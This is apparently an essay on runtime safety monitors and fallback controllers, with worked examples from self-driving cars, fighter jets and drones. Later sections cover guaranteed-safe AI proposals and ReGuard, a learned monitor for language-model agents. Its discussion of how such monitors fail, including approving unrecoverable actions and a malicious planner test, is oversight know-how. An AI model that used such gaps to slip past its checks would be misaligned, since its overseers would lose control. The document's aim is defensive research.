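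### A small trusted base for a car

Standard Simplex designs leave perception in the trusted base, and in a self-driving car perception is usually more complicated than control.

Jackson and colleagues considered giving the monitor its own, simpler perception system but decided it would not work. They want a monitor that is simple enough to verify, prevents collisions in a wide range of conditions, and avoids false triggers. But a simple monitor can't reliably tell snow from a real obstacle. If it brakes whenever enough laser points reflect off something close, it may miss a motorcycle that reflects too few points, or stop on an empty road in heavy snow.

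Their alternative, certified control, makes the untrusted driving software find the evidence that its proposed action is safe. The software submits the action with a "certificate", a selection of sensor readings meant to show this. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the software can choose which ones to submit but cannot invent them. The monitor only checks the certificate, which is much easier than finding it. Similarly, checking that a list is sorted is easier than sorting it, and checking a mathematical proof is easier than finding one.

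For driving straight ahead, the certificate is a set of lidar points (laser reflections) spread across the lane. The monitor checks that every point is beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points reach the edges of the lane, and that the gaps between them are small. If all three checks pass, nothing larger than the gaps is within the stopping distance. The software can leave out reflections from snowflakes, but if it leaves out those from a real obstacle, it creates a large gap and the monitor rejects the certificate.

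Jackson and colleagues tried this on a car one-tenth of normal size, using confetti for snow. The monitor accepted certificates when the road was clear despite the confetti. When they altered the driving software so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables representing fallen branches, the monitor rejected the certificate.

The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that produced the certificates. All but 98 of those lines were in general-purpose libraries, so the software's purpose-written code was only about three times as long as the monitor. But verifying the software would have meant verifying the libraries too. A small program takes far less work to prove correct than a large one. Jackson and colleagues cite the operating system kernel seL4, where about 10,000 lines of code required about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years of work.

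A hand-written proof shows that the monitor's code does what it should, and an automated solver checked the geometric argument for up to 100 points. The safety argument still assumes that the sensors, low-level controls and actuators work correctly. The monitor does not identify objects, so it cannot tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size. It can also miss a tall, very thin obstacle.

Certified control also relies more on the fallback, because the monitor intervenes even on a clear road if a bug prevents the driving software from assembling a good certificate. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but admit that this is more of a problem when "safety interventions are themselves risky". The distance check ensures that the car has room to brake before an obstacle ahead, at least if the obstacle is not moving towards it, but does not protect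 the car from being hit from behind.

### One manoeuvre for a fighter jet

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saved the unconscious student pilot over Arizona. Its designers gave it only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull of about 5 g.

The FAA VAIL Project, which is developing open-source versions for other aircraft, lists the requirements in order of priority in *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*:

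1. Do no harm. If the system cannot confirm that its information about the aircraft's attitude is correct, it switches itself off.
2. Do not impede the pilot. The system stays out of the way unless a collision is imminent.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

The purpose of the system is put last partly for historical reasons. Amy Burns of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) told Air & Space Forces Magazine that engineers had already fitted the F-16 with six different warning systems, and the accident rate had not changed. Warnings could not help an unconscious pilot, and they often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched the systems off.

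The second requirement moves the trigger closer to the edge of the recoverable set. Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored terrain map, and acts at the last instant. Acting this late reduces false triggers but leaves less room for errors in the map, the position or the prediction.

A fighter can rely on one manoeuvre because its engine is powerful enough for a steep climb. Slower aircraft climb less well, so the FAA VAIL Project gives them at least three options: climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right. The project says choosing between them is no more complicated than detecting the danger. But the choice adds another possible point of failure, and Cruise's robotaxi chose wrongly when it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

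Confidence in Auto GCAS comes largely from flight tests. Edwards Air Force Base reports in *Keeping the warfighter safe* that the test team carried out more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in a 2010 project. Engineers then adjusted the predictions, manoeuvres and altitude margins to protect pilots in more situations with fewer false triggers.

The US Air Force began using the system on F-16s in 2014. By July 2020 it had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, according to AFRL. *Auto GCAS*, a later, undated page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system, so they are not neutral, but a save is fairly clear when the pilot was unconscious and the aircraft was heading for the ground.

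Auto GCAS may not have ended such accidents entirely. The FAA VAIL Project says that no F-16 has had one since the Air Force installed the system. But *Investigation*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that an F-16 crashed in Michigan in December 2020, killing its pilot, and that investigators described the crash as "controlled flight into terrain", the standard term for this kind of accident. It is unclear whether that aircraft had Auto GCAS. An AFRL specialist made a narrower claim, that Auto GCAS had "essentially solved" the problem for two versions of the F-16, Blocks 40 and 50.

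When the first requirement takes priority, the fallback can be unavailable when it is needed, as in a crash in South Korea in May 2023. About 11 seconds after take-off, an F-16 flying in cloud partly lost electrical power, according to the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*. The pilot's main horizon display began to show false information without warning. The power loss also disabled Auto GCAS, so it didn't pull the aircraft up. The pilot became disoriented and ejected at 710 feet (216 metres).

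This was a common-cause failure, since one fault misled the pilot and disabled the guard, Auto GCAS. But Auto GCAS could not have levelled the wings reliably without knowing where the horizon was, and pulling up in the wrong attitude can fly an aircraft into the ground. When Auto GCAS does nothing, the pilot is still flying, so doing nothing is about as safe as not having the system. That would not be true of a guard on an aircraft without a pilot.

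### Backups for advanced AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar approach for advanced AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Developers would write a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then check a proof that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification.

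In case it is wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest backups at several levels, each with a smaller specification and weaker assumptions than the one above. For a delivery drone, for example, the main software's specification might be to deliver a parcel without entering restricted airspace, on the assumption that its map and the weather forecast are correct. A first backup might only have to land at the nearest prepared site, which requires a working navigation system and enough battery. The last backup might cut the motors and open a parachute. Its specification is only that the drone comes down slowly, and it depends on little more than the parachute opening.

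Each backup is easier to trust than the one before, until the developers reach one simple enough to accept. But the last backup may protect very little. For example, a parachute may be the last backup for a drone, which can still land on a motorway.

David Dalrymple also wrote the thesis for Safeguarded AI, a research programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). That thesis includes a backup policy too. Both documents are research proposals, so they don't show that anyone can build such a backup for a general-purpose AI.

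In the worked example, the trigger at 3.75 was safe because the agent could not apply more than 0.5 in one step. An AI agent that writes software, sends messages and spends money has no obvious equivalent of this limit. One message could have almost no effect, or it could persuade someone to do something irreversible. Without a limit on what the agent can do between checks, engineers cannot work out when the fallback must begin.

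Developers can limit the harm an agent can do by restricting its powers. If a program can move at most £100 a day between two accounts, the most harm it can do in a day is easy to calculate. Proving a fallback safe in this way is therefore most plausible for AI systems with narrow powers, even if they are very capable. Wider powers make an agent more useful but the proof harder, so there will be pressure to do without the proof.

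### Every proof depends on a model

A common objection is that the proofs are about models, while the harm happens in the real world. Mitsch and Platzer agree with the premise, writing that formal verification gives strong guarantees only for models and that any model of physics deviates from reality.

A small error in the model can make the fallback fail even when every step of the proof is valid. Suppose x in the worked example really grows by 25 per cent per step instead of 20. The growth factor is then 1.25 instead of 1.2, an error of about 4 per cent, but the fallback can now recover only when x is below 4, so the recoverable set is a fifth smaller. If the monitor still triggers at 3.75, the agent can push x to about 5.2 before the fallback starts, and the machine leaves the safe set eight steps later.

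Engineers had calculated the trigger and the fallback from one model, so the same error spoiled both. Borquez and Fisac's guard had the same problem when they reduced the tyre grip.

One response is to prove the result for a range of conditions. If the growth factor could be as high as 1.3 and the fallback might deliver only 80 per cent of its strength, it can recover only from values below about 2.67. The monitor must then trigger at about 1.67 instead of 3.75. The proof holds under much larger errors, but the agent has less than half its former room to work in. Engineers have to decide how much of the agent's usefulness to give up for protection against errors that may never occur.

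Another response is to watch for signs that the model is wrong and then switch to a backup that assumes less. This combines Mitsch and Platzer's monitor with the layers that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. But the warning can come too late. Suppose the engineers have a second fallback at full strength, with a proof that covers growth factors up to 1.3. This fallback can recover only if x is below about 3.33. If x is 3 and the agent adds 0.2, the original model predicts 3.8. The monitor measures 3.95 and correctly detects that the model is wrong, but x is already outside the range that the second proof covers.

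The second fallback is guaranteed to work only if the monitor keeps x within the smaller range at all times. So a backup with weaker assumptions adds protection, but it also restricts what the agent may do during normal operation. A less demanding specification can ease this restriction, because in many systems it can be met from more states.

Some errors come from things the model leaves out. A model of braking may omit the car behind, and a model of flight may omit the power supply to the instruments. Proving the result for a wider range of growth factors does not correct these errors.

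The objection that proofs depend on models is a good reason to doubt anyone who calls a system safe because of a proof but doesn't state the assumptions. It is a weaker reason to avoid proofs, because the alternatives also depend on models. Mitsch and Platzer point out that without a model, a test shows only what happened in that test. To conclude anything about tomorrow's drive from yesterday's, engineers have to assume that the two are alike in the ways that matter.

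A proof at least makes the assumptions explicit. The proof for the example machine needs only a few: how fast x grows, how strong the fallback is, how much the agent can do in one step, how accurately the monitor measures x, and how long the switch takes. Engineers can measure each of these separately and check it again as the equipment ages, much as they can for a car's brakes or a fighter jet's climb. For an AI agent that acts through other people, listing the assumptions may be the hardest part.

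## Can a fallback be checked at the moment it is needed?

A proof made before deployment has to cover every state from which the fallback might start. A car in traffic has too many such states to check in advance, because each depends on where everyone else is and what they might do next. But the car is in only one state at a time, so an onboard program can check a single escape plan from that state and repeat the check a fraction of a second later.

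The agent may therefore take an action only if the system has already verified a plan for reaching safety from wherever that action leads. Otherwise, the system carries out the last plan it verified.

### A car with 50 metres of clear road

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is:

v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres

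The monitor decides every half second, and the car covers 10 metres in that time. A stationary obstacle lies 50 metres ahead, and the driving software proposes to carry on at the same speed. That would leave 40 metres, which is more than the 33.3 metres the car needs to stop. The monitor stores the plan "carry on for half a second, then brake fully" and lets the car carry on.

Half a second later the car has 40 metres left, and the software again proposes to carry on. That would leave 30 metres, which is too short for the car to stop. The monitor blocks this, and the car begins the braking plan it stored last time. It stops with 6.7 metres to spare.

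The software could have kept control by proposing to brake gently, at 2 metres per second squared, for that half second. The car would then have slowed to 19 metres per second with 30.25 metres left, and it needs 30.1 metres to stop from that speed. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a planner that looks for such compromises. When a proposal fails the check, the planner gradually shifts its acceleration towards that of the escape plan until the check succeeds.

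Designers also have to choose how harsh the escape plan should be. A gentle plan is more comfortable, but the car will use it more often. A plan that brakes at only 3 metres per second squared needs 66.7 metres to stop, so it would have had to start well before the car came within 50 metres of the obstacle.

### The proof by induction

The proof must show that the system has a verified plan at every step. A plan is verified if following it from the current state keeps the system inside the safe set, whatever happens within the stated assumptions, and brings it to a *final set*. The final set is an invariant set where the system can stay safely for as long as necessary.

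1. **The start.** The system begins with a verified plan. For a parked car, the plan is to stay parked.
2. **The step.** Suppose the system has a verified plan now. If the checker approves a new plan that begins with the agent's action, the new plan replaces the old one. If the checker rejects the new plan or runs out of time, the system carries out the next part of the old one. In both cases, the unused remainder is a verified plan for the next state.
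3. **The end.** If the system reaches the end of a plan, it is in the final set. A simple policy, such as keeping the brakes on, holds it there.

This argument does not depend on the quality of the agent or of the program that writes the plans. If that program writes bad plans, the checker rejects them and the system falls back more often than it needs to.

The proof needs the final set because a plan that is safe for five seconds could end with the car moving fast and one metre from a wall. Pek and Althoff define "invariably safe sets" as sets of states from which a vehicle can stay safe indefinitely. A plan that ends in such a set needs checking only up to that point.

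This is also how the method deals with the regress. Each time the system makes a new plan, it checks the fallback in advance, from the state where the fallback would start. The checker does not act on the world, so it does not need a fallback of its own in the same sense. People still need reasons to trust the checker, but they no longer need a general proof that the fallbacks are safe.

### A plan supplied by the agent

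The escape plan can even come from the agent that nobody trusts. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, give an algorithm that works this way. At every time step:

1. The monitor asks the agent for its next action and for the actions it intends to take after that.
2. The monitor simulates them to see whether they lead to the "high assurance region", the states in which a trusted backup controller can keep the system safe from then on.
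3. If they do, the system carries out the first action and memorises the rest as a recovery plan.
4. If they don't, the system runs the recovery plan it memorised at the previous step. This returns it to the high assurance region, where the backup controller takes over for good.

When disturbances such as drag make the future uncertain, a fixed list of actions may not be enough. The agent then has to supply rules for reacting to the state at each moment, and the monitor computes all the states that could result.

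The algorithm can enforce rules about the order of events as well as rules about collisions. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, and convert it into a small program that reports whether the rule is satisfied, broken or still undecided. This works only for rules whose violation shows up at a definite moment, such as "always stay in the lane." It doesn't work for "reach the destination eventually," because the car might always get there later.

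Abate and colleagues tested the algorithm on a car one-tenth of normal size, with a human driver as the untrusted agent. Their rule, taken from the film *Back to the Future*, was that the car had to be moving at more than 2 metres per second when it passed a clock tower 2.54 metres from the start. In the high assurance region, the car could still stop before the tower. Beyond that region, the safe plan was to pass the tower above the required speed.

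The driver first proposed inputs that would satisfy the rule, so the monitor let the car leave the region. Then the driver proposed inputs that might have made the car pass the tower too slowly. The monitor switched to the memorised inputs, and the car passed fast enough, whereas a fallback that always braked could have broken the rule.

This demonstration covered one scenario and did not measure reliability. The system also had to delay every command by 250 milliseconds so that the monitor could receive the driver's intended actions in advance. A full-sized car at 20 metres per second travels 5 metres in that time.

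Abate and colleagues point out a trade-off between work done before deployment and work done while the system runs. The larger the region in which engineers have proved the backup controller safe, the easier it is to find a way back to that region. Advance proofs therefore remain useful even with run-time checks. Engineers can prove safety for a small, manageable region and use it as the final set, and the run-time check lets the system operate outside it.

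### Escape plans in traffic

Nobody can predict exactly how obstacles on a real road will move. Magdici and Althoff's *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* lets the car plan around the most probable movements of other vehicles, provided it always has an emergency manoeuvre that could stop it without a collision if they do something else. Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* developed this into a system fast enough for a full-sized car.

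In their system, any planner can propose an intended trajectory. A prediction program then works out everywhere each other road user could legally reach at each future moment. These regions grow quickly, so the intended trajectory often runs into one. Rejecting every such trajectory would leave the car with hardly anywhere to go.

The system finds the last point on the trajectory from which an escape is still guaranteed. It keeps the trajectory up to that point and attaches a fail-safe trajectory, in which the car brakes if braking is enough and otherwise swerves into the next lane. If the system verifies a new combination of the two before the car reaches that point, the car does not perform the emergency manoeuvre.

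One way for the fail-safe trajectory to end safely is at a sufficient distance behind the vehicle ahead. If that vehicle can brake at least as hard as the car, the required gap is:

v² / 2a − v_b² / 2a_b + v × reaction time

Here v and a are the car's speed and maximum braking, and v_b and a_b are those of the vehicle ahead. If both are travelling at 20 metres per second, both can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the car takes 0.3 seconds to react, the gap has to be at least 6 metres. If the engineers instead assume that the vehicle ahead can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the minimum gap more than doubles, to 14.3 metres.

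Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series and describe three scenarios:

| Scenario | Fail-safe manoeuvre |
|---|---|
| A foam car stood in the lane, and a deliberately malicious planner chose speeds and swerves at random | The car braked to a standstill just in front of the obstacle |
| A simulated car cut in and braked hard | The car swerved onto the shoulder |
| A foam pedestrian, with simulated movement, entered the lane too late for braking | The car swerved into the next lane, then braked to a stop |

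Verification took 13 to 26 milliseconds in these scenarios. The malicious planner is the most informative test because it shows the system working without the agent's cooperation. But these are selected results, so they do not give a failure rate.

A safe system could still be useless if it kept interrupting normal driving. To find out, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives by a human along a 17-kilometre route near Munich and later ran the system on the recordings, treating the driver's inputs as the agent's proposals. In the drive with the most interventions, the system checked 6,157 proposals and failed to verify 101 of them, or 1.6 per cent. The percentages they report imply these numbers:

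| Why the check failed | Cases | Pek and Althoff's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| The car's picture of its surroundings was too uncertain | 18 | Justified |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Justified |
| The prediction did not include right-of-way rules | 33 | False trigger |
| The solver failed to find an escape plan | 14 | False trigger |
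| A vehicle left the mapped area, so the system assumed it could go anywhere | 7 | False trigger |

A drive lasted about 23 minutes on average, so 54 false triggers is more than two a minute. This count overstates the number of separate interruptions, because one situation can fail several checks in a row. All seven cases in the last row came from one vehicle turning into a parking area. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30 per cent. Pek and Althoff think passengers would not notice this immediately, but a driver following closely might.

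The 14 solver failures show how the method tolerates faults in its own planner. Each time, the solver did not produce an escape plan, so the car would have used the previous one. Engineers can reduce the largest group of false triggers by adding right-of-way rules to the prediction, but the system would then rely on other drivers giving way.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) tested the approach on critical situations recorded in real urban traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even when its planner was unaware of any other road users. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) uses the same idea in a larger decision system, where each driving behaviour must supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its planned one. A separate verifier checks that the fail-safe trajectory avoids every place other road users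 could occupy in the worst case.

### Two controllers that nobody has verified

Hobbs and colleagues describe two schools of thought about backup controllers. One verifies the backup heavily, along with the monitor and the switch, while the other assumes nothing about the backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach for cyber-physical systems (CPS), which are machines run by software. Sha's original Simplex needs a verified backup, but this version allows both controllers to be wrong.

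The agent proposes a command, and the backup controller builds a sequence of commands that starts with it. A decision module then checks whether the sequence is "permanently safe", meaning that the system stays within its limits throughout the sequence and afterwards, if it repeats the last command forever. If so, the module replaces the stored sequence with the new one. Either way, the system then carries out the next command from the stored sequence.

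Mehmood and colleagues use the induction already described to prove that the system is safe whatever the two controllers produce, as long as it starts with a permanently safe sequence and the module never accepts an unsafe one. They add that safety alone is easy to achieve, since a module that rejects everything would satisfy the theorem.

A second theorem shows that the agent keeps control at every step if three conditions hold: the agent proposes only commands from which the system can recover, the backup controller always finds a recovery when one exists, and the module accepts every safe sequence. Real components will rarely meet all three conditions, so the module will sometimes overrule the agent unnecessarily.

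In one simulation, 12 robots started on a circle and each had to reach the opposite side. Mehmood and colleagues weakened both controllers on purpose by cutting short their calculations. The module rejected the proposals ten times and used the stored commands instead. Every robot arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum of 1.7.

A harder test simulated groups of F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup controller used neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of that system has covered only two aircraft at a time. The decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet (457 metres), three times the usual threshold for a near mid-air collision.

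| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent every aircraft on a wide detour. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly closer to their intended paths because it intervened only when the required separation was at risk. With 15 aircraft, the traffic moved in something like a roundabout, although nobody had programmed it to.

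The half-foot margin in the last row would mean little in real flight, because the module predicted the aircraft's motion with the same model that simulated it, apparently without wind or measurement error. Mehmood and colleagues did study such errors with seven robots, whose simpler motion allowed the module to compute all the possible outcomes in about 2 milliseconds. Doing the same for aircraft would be much harder.

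### When the sensors fail

A fallback is of little use if the system cannot see well enough to carry it out. Sinha and colleagues designed a controller for this case, called Fallback-Safe MPC. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again.

At each step, the controller makes a normal plan and a fallback plan. Only the normal plan may use the camera, but both must begin with the same action, so the rest of the fallback plan still fits the system's state if the monitor detects a camera failure at the next step. The recovery set at the end of the fallback serves as the final set.

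Keeping a fallback available restricts what the system does while everything is working. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road, and it could land safely on either side but not on the road itself. It slowed down and stayed within reach of a landing on the near side until it found a plan that would take it safely to the far side, and then it crossed. Sinha and colleagues compared it with a drone that looked for a fallback only after its camera had failed, and that drone came down on the road.

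In another simulation, the drone was using its camera to land when the camera failed. The drone climbed away into open space, which required knowing only its orientation and speed. A drone whose controller assumed the camera would keep working crashed. Both simulations gave the drone a perfect monitor, so they test the planning but not the ability to notice a failure.

Sinha and colleagues tested that ability with the taxiing aircraft, whose neural network had failed in the rain. The fallback was to brake to a stop, and the aircraft could always measure its speed correctly. It was harder to decide when the network's estimates had become too poor to use. They set the limit at an error of 7 degrees in heading or 1.3 metres in position.

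A separate program gave each camera image an anomaly score, which was higher the less the image looked like the training data. Sinha and colleagues recorded 100 runs and noted the score when the network's error first passed the limit. They then used conformal prediction, a statistical method, to set the alarm so that the probability of missing a new failure would be no more than a chosen value.

They tested the result on 900 further runs in varying weather. With the permitted risk set at 10 per cent, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80 per cent of the runs where the fallback stopped the aircraft, the aircraft would otherwise have failed. False triggers were close to zero even with a permitted risk of 5 per cent.

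The guarantee is a probability, and it assumes that the weather in use varies as it did in the recorded runs. To limit the risk to δ without having the alarm sound all the time, engineers need more than 1/δ − 1 recorded failures. That is 10 failures for a risk of 10 per cent, and about a million for a risk of one in a million. The approach is practical for a simulated aircraft on a runway, but it cannot by itself provide the very low failure rates that people expect from passenger transport.

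The design also has no way to return to normal operation after the alarm. For an aircraft stopped on a runway, a person would presumably have to take over.

### What people still have to trust

If the checker approves a bad plan, nothing later in the chain corrects the mistake, so both its program and its model of the machine have to be right. Suppose the road in the braking example is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, but the checker still uses 6. The car needs 50 metres to stop, but the monitor starts the stored plan only 40 metres from the obstacle, and the car hits it at about 9 metres per second (32 km/h). Checking the plan every half second does not help, because each check uses the same wrong number.

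A checker can cover a range of conditions, as an advance proof can, but it can also use the latest measurements. If the car detects rain, the checker can assume weaker braking from then on, whereas an advance proof has to cover the worst road the car might ever meet. But a stored plan that was valid on a dry road may already be useless when the car reaches a wet one.

Researchers are also trying to move more of the proof to run time. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) concerns certificates, mathematical functions meant to show that a controller is safe. A certificate that is a neural network may be wrong, so the method verifies it while the system runs, over a limited period ahead and with no preparation. Like checking one escape plan at a time, this reduces the work of verification but leaves open what happens after the period ends.

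Pek and Althoff's guarantee covers everything other road users may legally do. Their prediction can also adjust to individuals who break the rules, but it does not cover every possible violation. They write that if a collision still happens, it will be possible to show that someone else broke the traffic rules. This helps to settle who is to blame, but it does not protect the people in the car. In the Cruise accident, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the car's path, and a prediction of legal behaviour would probably not have included that.

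Road users the car cannot see are even harder to plan for. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies the method to streets where buildings or parked vehicles may hide someone. The car follows a "hopeful" plan only if a safe fallback will exist at the next step, wherever other road users might be by then. The paper's stated assumptions are that the car starts in a safe state with a safe plan, and that the calculation of where others could go is either exact or overestimates the area. In practice, this paper too uses the traffic rules to limit where others could go.

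Wider predictions are safer but make the car drive more cautiously, since a pedestrian on the pavement could always step out. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes learning the range of possible movements while driving, so that the car does not always have to plan for the worst case. However, if the learned range is too narrow, the checker will approve unsafe plans, so the learning becomes part of the trusted base.

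The induction shows that the car can always reach the final set, but the engineers still have to be right that the car is safe there. For many road vehicles the final set is a standstill, which is not safe in a live lane. Pek and Althoff mention standstill "in dedicated areas", which is stricter than stopping anywhere. For the F-16s, the final condition was that the aircraft were flying nearly level and had been moving apart for several seconds. This is enough if they continue straight ahead, but they cannot do that forever, and the simulation did not include mountains, other traffic or fuel.

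If the checker misses its computing deadline, the system continues with the stored plan, so a late answer is not dangerous in itself. But a timer has to detect the delay and start the plan on time, so the timer and the hardware it runs on belong to the trusted base. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the untrusted controllers on separate hardware so that they cannot crash the computer the decision module depends on.

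If the checker is often late, the system remains safe but keeps falling back. The simulation of one F-16 ran about 55 times faster than real time. A single processor simulating all 15 in turn could therefore simulate only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. The aircraft took nearly two minutes to cross the circle, so a real system would probably need faster code or more processors.

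The amount of computation needed also changes with the traffic. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff have the checker start with a quick, rough and cautious calculation, then refine the result if time remains. On a crowded street, the car may therefore brake for a danger that a more exact calculation would have ruled out, but it does not have to wait for an answer.

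Faster computers and better algorithms let systems plan more in the time available, but progress is uneven. Kungurtsev (2026), in *Riemannian Real-Time Optimization for Robotics Active Set SQP Parametric Pathfollowing*, presents a new method for controlling drones and robot arms that must improve its plan between one measurement and the next. The method does not yet run in real time when a robot arm has to plan the whole task of picking up and placing an object. A robot that needs a plan of that length for its escape would have to use a simpler plan, or stay close enough to a safe resting position that a short plan is enough.

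## Can a learned fallback be trusted?

Proofs and run-time checks both need a model of how the system behaves, and usually someone who can describe a safe manoeuvre. Engineers have both for brakes and aircraft, but often have neither for a robot arm pushing a USB plug into a socket, where a slight difference in angle can make the plug jam. No one has equations for how an online shop responds to a program's clicks, either.

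Knowing the equations may not be enough to calculate a recoverable set. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a standard method, but Goodall (2026) points out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of variables. If engineers divide each variable into 100 steps, three variables give a million combinations to check and six give a trillion.

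Designers can instead train a fallback by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, often in a simulator, and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. They could also block the bad action and leave the agent to find another, but this often fails. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports that when a checker blocked actions by language-model agents that use software tools, the agents failed to find a safe alternative in nearly 85 per cent of cases. They repeated themselves or stalled until they ran out of turns.

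A learned fallback has the same weaknesses as a learned agent. Nobody can read a neural network and confirm that it is safe, and it may fail in situations unlike those in its training. Mehmood and colleagues could use an unverified fallback because a trusted checker simulated each plan first. A designer who lacks a model of the system cannot build that checker, so has to learn the monitor as well.

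### Early versions

One early reason to train a fallback was to save people from resetting a robot by hand after every attempt. *Leave No Trace*, a 2017 method by Eysenbach and colleagues, trained one policy to do the task and another to return the robot to its starting state. The method ended an attempt early if the second policy seemed unlikely to bring the robot back.

Recovery RL applied a similar division to safety. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes one policy that pursues the task and another, the recovery policy, that tries to avoid violations. A "safety critic", a network first trained on recorded violations, estimates the probability that a proposed action will lead to a violation later. If the estimate is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

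### How ReGuard works

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a learned guard called ReGuard for agents that run on language models. Their objection to existing guardrails is that most detect a bad action and then refuse to act, which does not help a car already heading for an obstacle. ReGuard learns a monitor and a recovery policy together, in these steps:

1. **Margin.** The designers define a number that measures the distance to failure and is negative once failure has happened. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total in the cart.
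2. **Safety value.** The value of a state is the smallest margin that will ever occur from there on if the system does its best to stay safe. If the value is negative, failure is unavoidable.
3. **Value of an action.** This is the same quantity if the system takes a given action first and then does its best.
4. **Monitor.** If the agent's proposed action has a positive value, the agent may take it.
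5. **Recovery.** Otherwise, the guard takes the action with the highest value.

In symbols, with *s* for the state and *a* for the action:

V(s) = max over policies of (min over time of the margin)

Q(s, a) = min(margin after a, V(next state))

Suppose a car's closest distance to an obstacle would be 1.5 metres if it steered left and 0.8 metres if it steered right, while going straight would make a crash unavoidable. If the agent proposes steering right, the monitor allows it, although left is safer. If the agent proposes going straight, the guard steers left instead.

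Nobody can calculate these values directly for an agent that reads text, so ReGuard estimates Q by trial and error. After each action in the simulator, the training program moves its estimate towards:

0.01 × new margin + 0.99 × min(new margin, best Q in the next state)

A crash first lowers the estimate for the action just before it. With repetition, lower estimates spread back to earlier actions, until the monitor can flag the danger while there is still time to turn.

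ReGuard's network is a small language model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, which Pandya and colleagues trained further for 66 hours on a single graphics card. It doesn't require access to the guarded agent's internals, so they could use one guard with several agents.

### A car that steers from a written description

In the main test, a simulated car moved at a constant 10 metres per second. Every half second, the program chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. It received only a written summary of the car's position and heading, two obstacles, and the edges of the road.

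Pandya and colleagues first let each recovery policy steer all the time, without waiting for a monitor to call on it. For comparison, they trained a guard that received the car's exact state as numbers, and they also asked several general-purpose language models to steer without any special training:

| What steered the car | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guard with the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
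| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 22.3% | 72.5% |

ReGuard failed 5.6 percentage points more often than the guard that had the exact state, which seems a small increase given that ReGuard works from text. Some of the remaining failures may come from starting positions where any policy would have failed.

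The gap between ReGuard and the general-purpose models is less informative, because ReGuard had practised this task for 66 hours and the other models had not practised it at all. The two obstacles were also in fixed positions, apparently the same in training and testing, so the result does not show how ReGuard would do on a new track.

### Overestimating its own ability to recover

A monitor for a fallback has to predict whether that fallback will work. Pandya and colleagues tested this by allowing a proposed action, handing control to the recovery policy and recording whether the car stayed safe. ReGuard's monitor correctly approved 99 per cent of the actions from which its policy could recover, but it also approved 44 per cent of those from which the policy could not recover (a "true negative rate" of 0.56).

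This is a serious weakness because the guarantee in *Human-AI Safety* depends on accurate predictions of this kind, and ReGuard's errors are mostly in the dangerous direction. However, a model can easily get a high true negative rate by rejecting nearly everything. GPT-5 rejected 92 per cent of the hopeless actions but approved only 2 per cent of the recoverable ones.

A likely cause of the overconfidence is that the guard's rating of a state depends only on the action that looks best. Suppose all three of a car's possible actions lead to a crash, and each has a true value of −0.1. If each estimate is independently 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low with equal probability, at least one action will look safe seven times out of eight. ReGuard's training method, double Q-learning, reduces this bias but may not remove it.

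### A good fallback with a late monitor

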